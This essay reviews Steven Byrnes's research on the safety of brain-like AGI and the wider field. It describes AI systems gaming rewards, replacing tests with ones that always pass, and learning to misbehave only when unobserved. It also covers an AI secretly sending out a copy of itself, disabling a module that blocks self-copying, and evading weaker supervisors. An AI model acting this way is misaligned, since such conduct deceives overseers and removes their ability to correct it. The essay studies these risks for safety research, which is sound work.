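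The claim that learners exploit faulty rewards has the best evidence. Researchers call this *specification gaming* and have collected many examples. A program that played Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. An AI that earns points when its code passes a set of tests can replace the tests with ones that always pass. Byrnes imagines a more alarming case, in which an AI runs a company and gets reward only for a higher share price. It makes good decisions for a year or two while it works out how to hack the stock exchange.

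Many researchers stopped worrying about such failures after ChatGPT appeared, because an LLM asked to help make paperclips helps in an ordinary, human way. Byrnes replies that a brain-like AGI would get its desires from a reward function written in code, and the code would do what the programmers wrote even if they meant something else.

They could instead train a network on examples of good and bad behaviour and use its ratings as the reward. Companies already train LLMs in a similar way, but they limit how much this training can change the model. Without a limit, the LLM finds outputs that the network wrongly rates highly and may end up printing "bean bean bean". That is harmless because an LLM's abilities don't come from this kind of training. A brain-like AGI's abilities would come from reinforcement learning, so Byrnes expects it to exploit the network's errors intelligently. Not every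 error leads to disaster, though. A robot that gets slightly too much reward for hot coffee may just serve it too hot.

How much harm an error does depends partly on how far ahead the AGI plans. A robot that cares only about the next cup would gain little from a copy of itself on the internet. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes describes an AI in a laboratory that wants to write a great scientific paper. If it could secretly send out a copy of itself, this "friend on the outside" could earn money, run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters. Such a copy would help with almost any ambitious goal.

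Byrnes expects AGI to have long-range goals because people will want it for ambitious projects such as building a company, and the best way to complete such a project is to want it completed. A proposal called MONA would avoid such goals by rewarding each step according to whether an overseer approves of it, without waiting to see where it leads. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make the AI less capable, a loss some developers might accept. He also thinks an AGI could have other desires alongside its long-range ones. Someone who wants to be a good friend, for example, cares about how they treat people as well as the results. An AGI that plans far ahead would have a use for power, but whether it would pursue power ruthlessly depends on what else its rewards had taught it to want.

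Programmers have usually dealt with faulty rewards by trial and error, watching what the system does, changing the reward or the training, and running it again. Byrnes accepts that this has worked in all research so far, and he thinks companies could make a great deal of money from AI agents that way. He expects it to fail when an agent understands that bad behaviour leads to correction and can wait for a chance to do something that nobody can reverse. Until then, the agent would behave as well as one with good motives. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning while it worked, so its ideas could change considerably within months of passing its tests.

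This claim depends on how the ability to deceive develops. If AGI improved gradually, clumsy attempts at deception would come first and warn people. Byrnes doesn't find that reassuring. He writes that OpenAI's o3 model lied a lot, but that its lies were obvious and companies know how to train away obvious faults. He worries about what a more capable system would learn from the same training.

### Learning not to get caught

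Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on what an AI visibly does and on the state of the world. Almost all reward functions in the research literature are behaviourist, including those for LLMs. He objects that penalising an AI for stealing in practice penalises it for getting caught.

Suppose the coffee robot gets a reward of 1 for each cup it delivers. It needs ten minutes to make one but only two to take one from a colleague's desk. Its makers don't want it to steal, so whenever somebody sees it take a cup, it gets −10 instead of 1. In a busy office, where the chance that somebody sees is one half, a theft is worth:

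0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5

The robot soon stops stealing in busy offices. When the office is nearly empty and the chance of being caught is 1%, a theft is worth 0.99 − 0.10, or 0.89, which is slightly less than the reward for an honest cup, but stealing takes a fifth of the time. A robot that learns to check whether anyone is around will therefore score higher than one that never steals. If the makers raise the penalty to 100, the same theft is worth −0.01 and the robot has no reason to attempt it. But the harsher penalty also gives it a reason to hide more carefully, because reducing the chance of being caught to 0.1% brings the value of a theft back up to about 0.90.

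The robot could learn "never steal when someone might see" even though "never steal" is a simpler rule. Byrnes points out that reinforcement learners already handle exceptions. For example, a program that plays Pac-Man can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue, because eating them then earns points.

The makers could also set traps, such as an unattended cup in a room with a hidden camera. Byrnes thinks developers should use traps as a check, but he doubts that traps would remove the desire to steal. He imagines a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. Later a riot leaves the front door open, with a bus outside about to leave for another country. If punishment had removed his desire to escape, he would stay in the empty prison and wait for the police, which Byrnes thinks is absurd to expect. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone still likes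 good ones, and gets better at telling them apart.

The comparison is imperfect because the prisoner wanted freedom before any guard punished him, whereas the coffee robot starts with no interest in theft and has to discover that stealing brings reward. If its makers caught nearly every early attempt, it might never find out. Byrnes replies that they can't catch everything, because there is no clear line between serious misconduct and behaviour that is barely wrong, such as between manipulation and flattery, or between covering one's tracks and failing to mention a minor problem. After criticism from readers, he gave this argument less emphasis and conceded that it isn't decisive. He also says that his overall case isn't "airtight", since reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy with the highest score.

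His argument is a strong reason not to trust good behaviour under this kind of training, because two robots with quite different motives could earn the same rewards. It is weaker as a prediction of which motive a robot will have, since that depends on what the robot got away with early on and whether its reward function could take into account anything besides its behaviour, as Byrnes hopes to arrange.

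### When the learner outgrows its steering

Even a well-designed reward function has to keep control of a learner as it becomes more capable. In the discussion of *Inner alignment in the brain*, a reader called Byrnes's picture of the brain "highly non-robust to relative scale". The reader wrote that a much stronger neocortex could probably find a way to trick or get round the subcortex, either to obtain more reward or to avoid further correction. Byrnes agreed, and expected that unless designers took great care, the learner would at some point become clever enough to undermine its steering and keep whatever goals it then had.

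People already do this in small ways. Someone may refuse to try an addictive drug because they know it would change what they want, and they want to protect their present goals from their own reward system. Hawkins's book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and he is in favour of doing so. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins plans to outwit his own drives but can't see what might go wrong when a machine has similar drives.

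A machine would have more ways to do it, and *Foom & Doom 2* explains why some of them would be hard to correct. A brain-like AGI would choose plans using a learned value function, which estimates future reward. The estimate can be wrong for a plan the AGI has never tried. This error usually does little damage, because the AGI carries out the plan, receives less reward than it expected, and adjusts the estimate. But if the plan is to edit the reward function or to send a copy of itself elsewhere, the correction comes too late. If the AGI deliberately avoids an experience, like the person who refuses the drug, the correction never comes. Byrnes thinks failures of inner alignment matter mainly in these two situations. He says LLM researchers often worry about many others because they have in mind a system that stops learning when its makers release it.

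Hawkins's safety features have the same problem with relative strength. Byrnes considers a module that detects and blocks an AI's attempts to copy its own source code. The module would be useful while the AI was young and likely to do something dangerous by accident. But unlike a car, which never tries to defeat its brakes, a more intelligent AI that wanted to copy itself would try to disable the module or get round it.

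A strong learner could escape its steering, as the reader's objection shows, but it would also need a reason to do so. In 2020, Byrnes mentioned two hopes, though he was confident in neither. One was that an AGI that wanted people to be able to correct it might repair a broken safety module. The other was to strengthen the steering side with less powerful AIs, which could run faster, run in many copies, and use tools to look inside the learner.

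By 2025 he had become more doubtful about using weaker AIs to supervise more capable ones. The supervisor would have to learn the new ideas the more capable AI had come up with, and those ideas might change the supervisor's own goals. Spot checks would also be difficult. If an AI had spent six months planning a new company, nobody could judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it had learned in that time, which would be nearly as much work as redoing the whole project.

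### Does the good behaviour of LLMs count against this?

People who talk to LLMs every day may find this danger far-fetched, because LLMs are usually polite and helpful. *How hard a problem is alignment?* argues that the danger has fallen over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of LLMs and progress in aligning them, though it guesses that only 10 to 20% of the work is done. Byrnes agrees that the LLMs of a few years ago were probably not secretly plotting while behaving well, but he objects that their good behavior came from a source that a brain-like AGI would not have.

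During the first stage of training, when the next letter in a text is "a", an LLM becomes more likely to write "a" in that position. It copies what it observes, so it picks up human habits, including decency, without any reward for decency. People don't learn like this. When someone takes up skateboarding, their admirers may take it up too, but people who despise them become less likely to. A brain-like AGI would learn how people behave by observing them, but that alone wouldn't make it behave the same way.

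Byrnes describes LLM training in three stages. The first, imitation, produces mostly decent behaviour, but also a good deal that is incoherent or bad-tempered. Training on human ratings then removes most of the bad temper. This training can't distinguish sincere good behaviour from good behaviour that would stop given an opportunity to misbehave, but imitation leaves little of the insincere kind. Finally, companies use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which rewards success by any available means. Byrnes thinks this makes LLMs more ruthless, and he cites users who found that newer models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He gives Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot as an example of misbehaviour without reinforcement learning. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney and made death threats, was badly misaligned, but in a recognisably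 human way.

The natural reply is that LLMs now receive a lot of reinforcement learning and still behave fairly well. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* cites Yann LeCun's old comparison, in which prediction is the bulk of a cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. It adds that for AI agents, reinforcement learning may now use more than a cherry's share of the computing power. A commenter on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that an LLM built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even as reinforcement learning made it far more capable.

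Byrnes answered the point about reinforcement learning in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). He cites a guess that 20% of training computation goes to reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and says the share could be over half. But computation is a poor measure of how much a model learns. A model learns something from every word it imitates, while reinforcement learning may give it only one score at the end of a long attempt. On the estimates he cites, reinforcement learning could use half the computation and supply only 0.01% of the information. He also notes that the text in which LLMs reason towards an answer is still mostly readable. If reward had reshaped the models completely, he would expect this text to have drifted towards gibberish, because the reward doesn't require it to make sense.

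Byrnes cites conflicting experiments on whether this training gives a model new abilities. Yue and colleagues found that the original model could generally solve the same problems as the trained one, given up to about a thousand attempts. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported the opposite for some tasks, which the original model failed however often it tried. Byrnes doubts that Liu's result shows a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is 1 in 10²⁰, so nobody would ever see it succeed. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model succeeds 36% of the time, even though it could already do each step some of the time before training.

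Byrnes warns readers not to rely too much on these experiments. They date from 2025 and used open models, which companies had trained less than their best ones. A reader asked whether anyone had repeated the thousand-attempt test on a leading model from 2026, which would be better evidence. *RL in Name Only?* argues that researchers usually simplify LLM training so much that it hardly needs reinforcement learning methods. If so, experience with LLMs may be a poor guide to a system that learns from months of consequences in the world.

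A commenter on the 2026 essay raised a more basic objection to measuring influence by information. Knowing which pastry a particular bakery sells takes up space in a model and has nothing to do with safety, but a small change to the model's goals could matter enormously. The commenter added that a reinforcement learning program fits in about 500 lines of code. Byrnes replied that imitation supplies goals too. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. But he called the commenter's overall view "very reasonable", and neither could say how quickly reinforcement learning dilutes the good behaviour that comes from imitation.

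The 2026 evidence therefore supports Byrnes fairly well on where LLMs get their abilities, but much less well on where they get their goals. He sees a bad sign either way. If imitation still dominates and the models have already begun to cheat, more reinforcement learning could make them much worse. Optimists can answer that the cheating comes partly from faulty training tasks that companies will repair. Byrnes agrees that repairs will help but doesn't know whether they can eliminate the problem.

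Good behaviour in LLMs is weak evidence about brain-like AGI, whichever side is right about LLMs, because it might depend on their initial training to imitate human text. Byrnes's view would be much less plausible if a capable agent learned from scratch by reinforcement and treated people kindly without being rewarded for it. No such agent exists, and programs like AlphaZero are too limited to test his view, since playing chess gives them no opportunity to treat people well or badly.

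### How suddenly it could happen

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that weak versions of a brain-like AGI won't be around for long, which would leave programmers little time to study its faults. Once this kind of AI does something impressive that LLMs can't, he expects superintelligence to follow within two years, and perhaps within the same week. The research in between might take 0 to 30 person-years, whereas he says that *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast about LLMs, implies millions for a similar jump.

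His reasoning starts from the fact that eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and nobody has to redesign the brain when one of them wants to learn industrial design or fly a new kind of drone. An AGI that could work things out in the same way wouldn't need a separate research project for each new job. Engineers could then improve on the brain with methods evolution didn't have, such as adding more artificial neurons, running them faster, and making thousands of copies that share what they learn.

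Byrnes also expects the computing requirements to be modest. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI from scratch and run it at human speed. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, mostly in 2022, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would need 1,000 times fewer:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10²²

In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2022, and to finish in a couple of weeks. That estimate is roughly right, since an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second and ten of them running at full speed would need 23 days.

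The starting figure is much less certain. It comes from Byrnes's views about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in this essay. One rough estimate of the computation in a human lifetime is 3 × 10²³ operations, which is 15 times his figure but would still have cost only about $200,000 in 2025. If his figure is too low by a factor of 1,000, training would take as much computation as GPT-4 did, and far fewer groups could afford it. Memory may be a bigger obstacle than computation, because storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take about 100 terabytes, roughly 3,000 times what the best gaming graphics card holds. A machine may not need to store every synapse, but nobody can say how many it could leave out until somebody finds the algorithm.

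In the discussion below the essay, several people objected to the idea of a sudden jump. The commenter who expected early brain-like learners to be weak and expensive used the game of Go to estimate how long they might stay that way. The commenter estimated from DeepMind's Go programs that ten times as much computation raised performance by two to four standard deviations of human skill. Getting from a skilled amateur to far beyond the world champion, a climb of 5.5 standard deviations, would then take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, the commenter expected only about 1.2 standard deviations for each factor of ten. The same climb would then take nearly 40,000 times as much computation, which even a rich company would need years to supply.

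Another commenter argued that evolution changes brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful. On this view, the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of improvements (the commenter imagined 20), and a machine with half of them should be partly useful. Someone replied that inventors also developed the modern steam engine in small steps, but an engineer who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. This reply is fair if engineers copy the brain, but weaker if they reinvent its methods by trial and error, because they would then tend to build on whatever already worked.

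Developers could also combine a new learning algorithm with imitation of human text, which would make weak versions useful earlier and the jump less sudden. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. If Alice automatically repeated whatever she heard Bob say, she would learn less than if she noticed that she didn't understand him and asked what he meant. But a designer could train a system on human text first, then let it learn by noticing and asking about what it doesn't understand. Such a system might also pick up some of the decency that LLMs get from imitation.

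Paul Christiano, who made the case for studying prosaic AGI, has long expected gradual progress. He predicted that the world economy would double over four years before it ever doubled in one. A Christiano-style objection to Byrnes is that engineers would use the advantages of speed, size and copying before they had a human-level system, to make up for a worse algorithm. Byrnes answers that something would still have to hold progress back for years after the AI became impressive, and he can't think what it would be. Since nobody has seen the algorithm, his failure to think of a bottleneck is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

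His main defence is that his critics have misread where the jump starts. He accepts that there may be years of weak brain-like systems, but he expects people to ignore them because LLMs will do everything better. His 0 to 30 person-years begin only when the new kind of AI overtakes LLMs at something important. This makes his claim more plausible, and increasingly so as LLMs improve, because a system that overtakes them will already be very capable. But it also makes the claim less dramatic, because by then the world would have LLMs that can do much of its skilled work, and people could use them to study the weak brain-like systems.

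The cost of computing also affects who could build the AGI. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train one once somebody published the method, and governments would gain little by watching the largest data centres. A group with a secret method and a long lead could go slowly and test each step, but he thinks this would gain months at most. If the commenters are right, the first useful versions would need large data centres, and a few companies would have at least a year to find faults before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

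## Proposals for giving a brain-like AGI safe motives

If superintelligence could follow within months of the first impressive brain-like AGI, developers will have little time to invent a good reward function, so Byrnes is trying to work one out beforehand. He has had two plans since at least 2022, and in *My AGI safety research* (2025) he wrote that both had severe and possibly unsolvable problems. *Two paths forward* (2026), part of his revised series, calls them *controlled AGI* and *social-instinct AGI*. In the controlled AGI plan, developers decide what they want the AGI to want and put that desire in place directly. In the social-instinct AGI plan, they copy some of the innate drives that make people care about each other, and the AGI develops its own desires from there.

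### Attaching value to a concept

Byrnes explained the controlled-AGI plan in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), using a thought experiment. The person you most admire tells you that the moon is wonderful, and you are completely won over. You spend more time looking at it, you might apply to train as an astronaut, and you would certainly oppose a villain who wanted to blow it up. In machine-learning terms, your value function has changed in one place. Byrnes assumes that the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

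value of a thought = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here each v is the value of a concept, and each w is its share of the thought. If "moon" has a value of 10, "poster on the wall" has a value of 0, and each makes up half the thought, then the idea of a moon poster has a value of 5. Changing one concept's value therefore affects many plans, without anyone having to list them.

Developers would do the same thing to an AGI. With "human flourishing" as the goal, the procedure is:

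1. Let the AGI learn about the world and human language until it has a concept of human flourishing.
2. Record which of its artificial neurons become active when, for example, somebody in a video says "human flourishing".
3. Study when else those neurons are active and what they connect to, in case they stand for the spoken words or for people in videos.
4. Edit the value function so that these neurons give a thought a very high value, and let the values of other concepts fade.

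Seth Herd, in *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023), picked this as one of the two most practical plans he had found. In his version, developers ask the AGI to think about the goal and then strengthen the connections from whatever becomes active to the part that assigns value.

Byrnes used human flourishing as his example partly because it is easy to find in videos. "Being helpful and accepting correction" would be harder to find, because developers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful and could not tell whether it was pretending. He doesn't expect the edited AGI to fool itself into believing that people are flourishing, because that would be a bad plan judged by its current values.

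The edit is hard to time because the AGI must already understand flourishing but not yet be able to resist being edited. The AGI also has to value useful habits, such as charging its battery, and might come to care about those more than about flourishing. Byrnes hopes the AGI will always value a means less than the end it serves, but he says he doesn't know whether it will.

Researchers have tried this kind of editing on a very small scale. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and their colleagues examined a network that steered a simulated mouse towards cheese. They found eleven places in the network that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity there. However, anybody can check where the cheese is in a maze, and the network wasn't learning while they edited it.

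Byrnes's main worry about the plan is continual learning. An AGI's concept of human flourishing would be a set of associations that go together in ordinary life. In the *Conclusion* (2026) to his series, he gives the example of a religious fundamentalist who believes in a false god. Talking them out of it fits some of what people mean by "helpful" and clashes with the rest. An AGI that invents new technologies and ideas will meet many such cases, and developers would not control how it resolved them. If they kept correcting it with labelled examples, it could learn to want whatever earns a good label, including the labellers' mistakes. If they stopped, nothing would correct it when its concepts shifted. Byrnes has gone back and forth between these options and likes neither. He is also uneasy because no person or animal has ever had motives that came about this way.

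### The argument from kind people

The social-instinct plan at least has a precedent in people, who have social drives and some of whom grow up wise and kind. Byrnes takes this as proof that such a plan could work in principle. If people can't bring about a good future, we are in trouble whatever we build, but if they can, then sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too.

The argument shows that human drives can lead to kindness, but not how often they do. Developers need to know this because they might run thousands of copies of whatever they get. Some people are cruel, and Byrnes thinks one common type of sociopath has the same drives as everyone else but feels the social ones very weakly. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment is hard" discourse seems alien* (2025), he said he hoped he hadn't implied that copying these drives was "definitely a great plan". Greater intelligence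 doesn't seem to make people kinder. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was brilliant and by all accounts a good person, with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and spent his later years promoting racist theories about intelligence.

An AGI would also differ from every human. It might have ten times as many neurons as a person, and it would probably not grow up in a human body, so developers could not predict its behaviour just by looking at people. *Two paths forward* says they need to understand exactly how innate drives combine with experience to produce moral feelings, which no textbook yet explains.

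Raising the AGI in a loving family would not make up for missing drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees this way, sometimes with gruesome results. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after it left home. Byrnes compares it to grown children who move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better than the ones their parents taught. Its upbringing could still matter if the AGI made permanent changes to itself early on.

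### Sympathy reward

To copy human drives, developers first need to know what those drives are. In two essays from late 2025, Byrnes described the effects of a circuit he had proposed a year earlier in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He thinks it lies in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but nobody has identified the neurons. *Social drives 1* (2025) covers one of the effects, *sympathy reward*, in which people feel pleasure when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and displeasure when that person seems to suffer. Just thinking about a friend's suffering is enough to cause displeasure, even if the friend is far away, because the circuit also receives input from learned predictors like those that let the word "spider" raise a person's heart rate.

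Byrnes gives no formula, but his description comes to roughly this:

sympathy reward ≈ F × A × H

F runs from 1 for a friend to −1 for an enemy. A is how strongly the body reacts to the other person, from 0 to 1, and depends on how important they seem. H is how they seem to feel, say from −10 to 10. A close friend in pain might produce a reward of 1 × 0.8 × (−5) = −4, which is felt as displeasure. Helping the friend until H reaches 0 removes the displeasure. Over a lifetime, a person who gets such rewards learns to want others to be well, and finds principles such as "prevent suffering" appealing.

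But a person can also stop the displeasure without helping anyone. Deciding that the sufferer is unimportant might lower A to 0.1 and bring the total to −0.5. Deciding that the sufferer is an enemy changes −4 to +4, so their pain becomes pleasant. The person can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, see them as less than a person, or look away. Byrnes thinks people do all of these, and that this is a large part of why people dehumanise others. He finds it more puzzling that anybody ever pays attention to a suffering friend, and suggests that people do so partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

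People can also feel sympathy for the wrong things. Byrnes's examples are teddy bears and, in his opinion, the chatbot LaMDA, which the Google engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help in 2022 because he believed it was conscious. Acting on sympathy can also mean ignoring what people want for themselves. Sympathy gives a person some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and an AGI with only this drive might put everyone on a heroin drip.

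Experiments on rats fit parts of this account. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason reported that rats learned to open a tube to free a trapped cagemate, even when the two could not meet afterwards. In later work by Bartal and colleagues, rats freed strangers of a familiar strain but not of an unfamiliar one. Rats that had grown up with another strain helped strangers of that strain and ignored their own. Rats on an anti-anxiety drug still opened a container of chocolate but did not free the trapped rat, as one would expect if sympathy depends on bodily arousal. The experiments don't show which circuit is responsible, and some researchers think the rats mainly wanted company. If the results do reflect sympathy, it was narrow and depended on the rats' upbringing.

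### Approval reward

The other drive is *approval reward*, the subject of *Social drives 2* (2025). The same hypothetical circuit produces it when the other person is thinking about you. People enjoy it when friends and idols seem to feel good about them, and suffer when those people seem to feel bad about them. Byrnes thinks this drive teaches people to seek credit and avoid blame, to want to be liked, and to follow the norms of people they admire. It also gives them a reason to enforce those norms. For example, a teenager whose friends like baggy jeans will wear them, and may mock a stranger who wears skinny jeans.

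Imagining approval brings a weaker version of the same reward, which is how Byrnes explains pride. He guesses that a typical person thinks about how they would look to others perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. Someone who takes pride in honesty has a motive to be honest even when alone. Wanting approval also limits what people do out of sympathy, because most people would be ashamed to drug a friend, however unhappy the friend was.

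The desire for approval also leads people to flatter others, hide mistakes and fight over credit. Powerful people surround themselves with flatterers because flattery feels nice, and their employees flatter them because approval from an important person is especially rewarding. Groups can end up caring deeply about almost anything because each member values what the others value.

Byrnes's biggest doubt about the social-instinct plan is that these drives may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society, where nobody has overwhelming power. People who break a norm usually risk being found out. Even when there is no risk, the idea of breaking one feels bad because it resembles times when they were caught, just as a giant spider in a sealed box still makes people nervous. But such feelings can fade with experience. An AGI that thought a hundred times faster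 than its makers could learn that they never notice, and might then stop being honest, much as the coffee robot learned to steal in an empty office.

In 2026 Byrnes argued both sides of whether such motives could survive extreme differences in power. On the pessimistic side, he noticed that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him. On the optimistic side, he worries about being caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and he doesn't much mind annoying people when he is sure he is right. This suggests to him that he takes pride in being honest, apart from any fear of exposure. He concluded that some of these motives can survive, but only in an agent with the right set-up. His evidence is mostly introspection, and he has never had that kind of power, so it justifies more work on the plan but not relying on it.

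### Reward design in 2026

That work also changed what Byrnes would try to build. He would leave out spite, and he would not aim for an AGI that simply pleases people, because it would tell them what they wanted to hear. He now favours an AGI with the temperament of a disagreeable nerd, which loves working things out and insists on telling the truth. It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and explain the options, and people would decide what to do. He calls this his favourite plan but expects it to fail, perhaps because the AGI will turn out to be dishonest or because people won't believe it.

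Such an AGI would need to take pride in honesty, and Byrnes illustrates two ways this could happen with Bob, a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might take up wine because people he admires love it. An AGI that learned honesty this way would be seeking approval, and would probably learn to *seem* honest first, because people react to how it comes across. Alternatively, Bob might love the taste, come to admire others who share his passion, and so become proud of sharing it. Byrnes would give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and hope that it developed a pride in truth in this second way. He explains his own scrupulousness like this. He admits that he may like the idea because it is familiar, and that an engineer who had never met a human would not design anything so roundabout.

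To code this, programmers would need a way to read human-like emotions in the AGI's internal activity, detectors for human faces and voices, and a rule that converts the two into reward. The detectors are the easiest of the three to build, but nobody has a complete model of human emotions, and Byrnes has not produced a working reward function. In the *Conclusion* he complains that reinforcement-learning researchers have mostly studied how to maximise rewards and have hardly asked what the rewards should be.

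The nearest thing to a test is DeepMind's *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), in which Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues gave simulated agents a rough version of the human dislike of unfairness. In one game, apples grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a river. Selfish agents tended to keep picking apples, but agents that lost reward for having more than the others did more of the cleaning. In another game, the apples ran out if agents picked too many. There it helped to penalise agents for having less than the others, because those agents then punished the ones that took too much. So a reward borrowed from human psychology can change how a group behaves, and even a drive like envy can be useful. But these agents only had to compare scores, not recognise feelings, and they had no way to take over the game.

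In 2026, William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley proposed training AIs to be averse to risk, so that an AI with odd goals would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. This would help with many designs, because it doesn't require the AI to care about people. Byrnes objects that the approach could fail when a rogue AI built by someone else threatens everyone. A risk-averse AI would want to remove that threat, and it would have a reason to escape if it thought escaping gave it a better chance of doing so than advising people. One supporter of the idea replied that people could hand the whole problem to the AI, so that it would have no need to rebel, but Byrnes answered that this amounts to setting the AI free.

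### Why reading the AGI's mind is not enough

Many of these problems would be easier if developers could look inside an AGI and see what it wanted, which *interpretability* research tries to make possible. A summary below *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives three reasons why Byrnes thinks interpretability isn't enough on its own. First, he expects an AGI's model of the world to grow to terabytes and to include new ideas that people would need years to understand, if they could understand them at all. Second, the model would keep changing, so any map of it would go out of date. Third, a company that stopped to check each change could lose to one that didn't. Developers who used interpretability to set the rewards would also have to choose again between a signal that the AGI can learn to exploit and one that they have stopped updating.

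Interpretability is still useful as one part of a plan. The controlled-AGI procedure depends on it to check that the right neurons represent flourishing, and the social-instinct plan may need it to find emotions. A Thought Assessor is a crude interpretability tool, since it indicates what a thought implies in one respect. Byrnes would also like somebody to build a very large, open map of human concepts. Cyc, a decades-old project to write down common sense in a form computers can use, already has hundreds of thousands of concepts. Developers could compare such a map with an AGI's activity on labelled examples to guess what it was thinking about. He puts the chance that AGI programmers would ignore the map, or gain little from it, at about 50%. Even a rough tool could reveal a serious problem while the AGI was still weak enough to correct.

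### Other ideas from the brain

Most neuroscientists who work on AI safety have started with something other than motives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, including Adam Marblestone, reviews several ways brain research might help. Researchers could copy how the brain represents what it senses, simulate brains together with their bodies, or train AI systems partly on brain recordings. They could also build more human-like cognitive architectures and use neuroscientists' methods to interpret AI systems. The proposal closest to Byrnes's is to infer the brain's *loss functions*, the quantities it learns to reduce.

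Some of this has worked on a small scale. In 2019, Zhe Li and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to represent pictures somewhat as a mouse's visual cortex does. The networks became better at recognising noisy images and harder to fool with deliberately altered ones. Since the roadmap appeared, Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) have trained a model on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice. It predicts how the neurons will respond to new videos, and needs little extra data to do the same for a new mouse. Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva (2025) trained speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models improved at tasks that depend on meaning.

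These projects could make AI systems more reliable, but a system with vision as good as a mouse's could still have any motives. Inferring the brain's loss functions would bear directly on motives, but progress is slow. In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes noted that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny cell groups with their own roles, most of which nobody has measured.

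Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should give AI a maternal instinct. He said that a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He thought an AI that cared about people like this would not want to lose the instinct, but he said he didn't know how to build such an AI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with the framing and called for AI that protects people's dignity and agency.

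Parental care has its own circuit, at least in mice. In 2014, Catherine Dulac's laboratory reported on a group of neurons in the preoptic area, next to the hypothalamus. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups, but when the researchers activated these neurons, the males groomed the pups instead. Destroying the neurons made parents neglect their young. This is much better evidence than Byrnes has for the circuit he proposes. But a mouse recognises a pup by simple cues such as smell, and developers would have to give an AGI some way to recognise eight billion adults as its children. Li's objection also applies here, because good mothers routinely overrule their babies. Hinton's proposal is a version of sympathy reward. An AGI without something like approval reward to make it respect people's wishes might keep them safe but never let them decide anything.

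In the position paper *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai, who studies complex systems at the University of Cincinnati, argues that researchers should change what they expect of an AGI. He wants safety standards to draw much more on animals and people, the only general intelligences we know. This usefully corrects the hope for an AGI with perfectly specified goals, since no parent or animal trainer has ever achieved that. The paper doesn't supply a reward function or an experiment. It also leaves open a difficulty raised by Byrnes's doubt about power. People can live with each other's imperfect motives partly because no one person is strong enough to overrule everyone else.

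## Why few safety researchers work on the brain route

Nobody has written a reward function that would make a brain-like AGI safe, and very few people are trying. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* divides the field into about 70 research agendas and estimates how many people work full time on many of them. Its estimate for brain-like AGI safety is 1 to 5 people. The entry lists one researcher, Steven Byrnes, and one funder, the Astera Institute.

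| Research agenda | Full-time workers |
|---|---|
| Adjusting LLMs' behaviour through training | more than 500 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 |
| Monitoring concepts inside a model | 50–100 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| What AI systems share with human brains and learning | 4 |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 |

Each theory agenda is as thinly staffed as the brain route, but there are nine of them, and the eight with estimates total between 14 and 73 people.

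All these numbers are rough. Arb's team spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and says it doesn't specialise in most of the topics. It adds in *Methodology* that one person can appear under several agendas, and that omitting someone is not strong evidence about their relevance. For example, the entry on brain-like AGI names only Byrnes as a researcher, but its list of recent work includes writing by his coworker Seth Herd and three other people.

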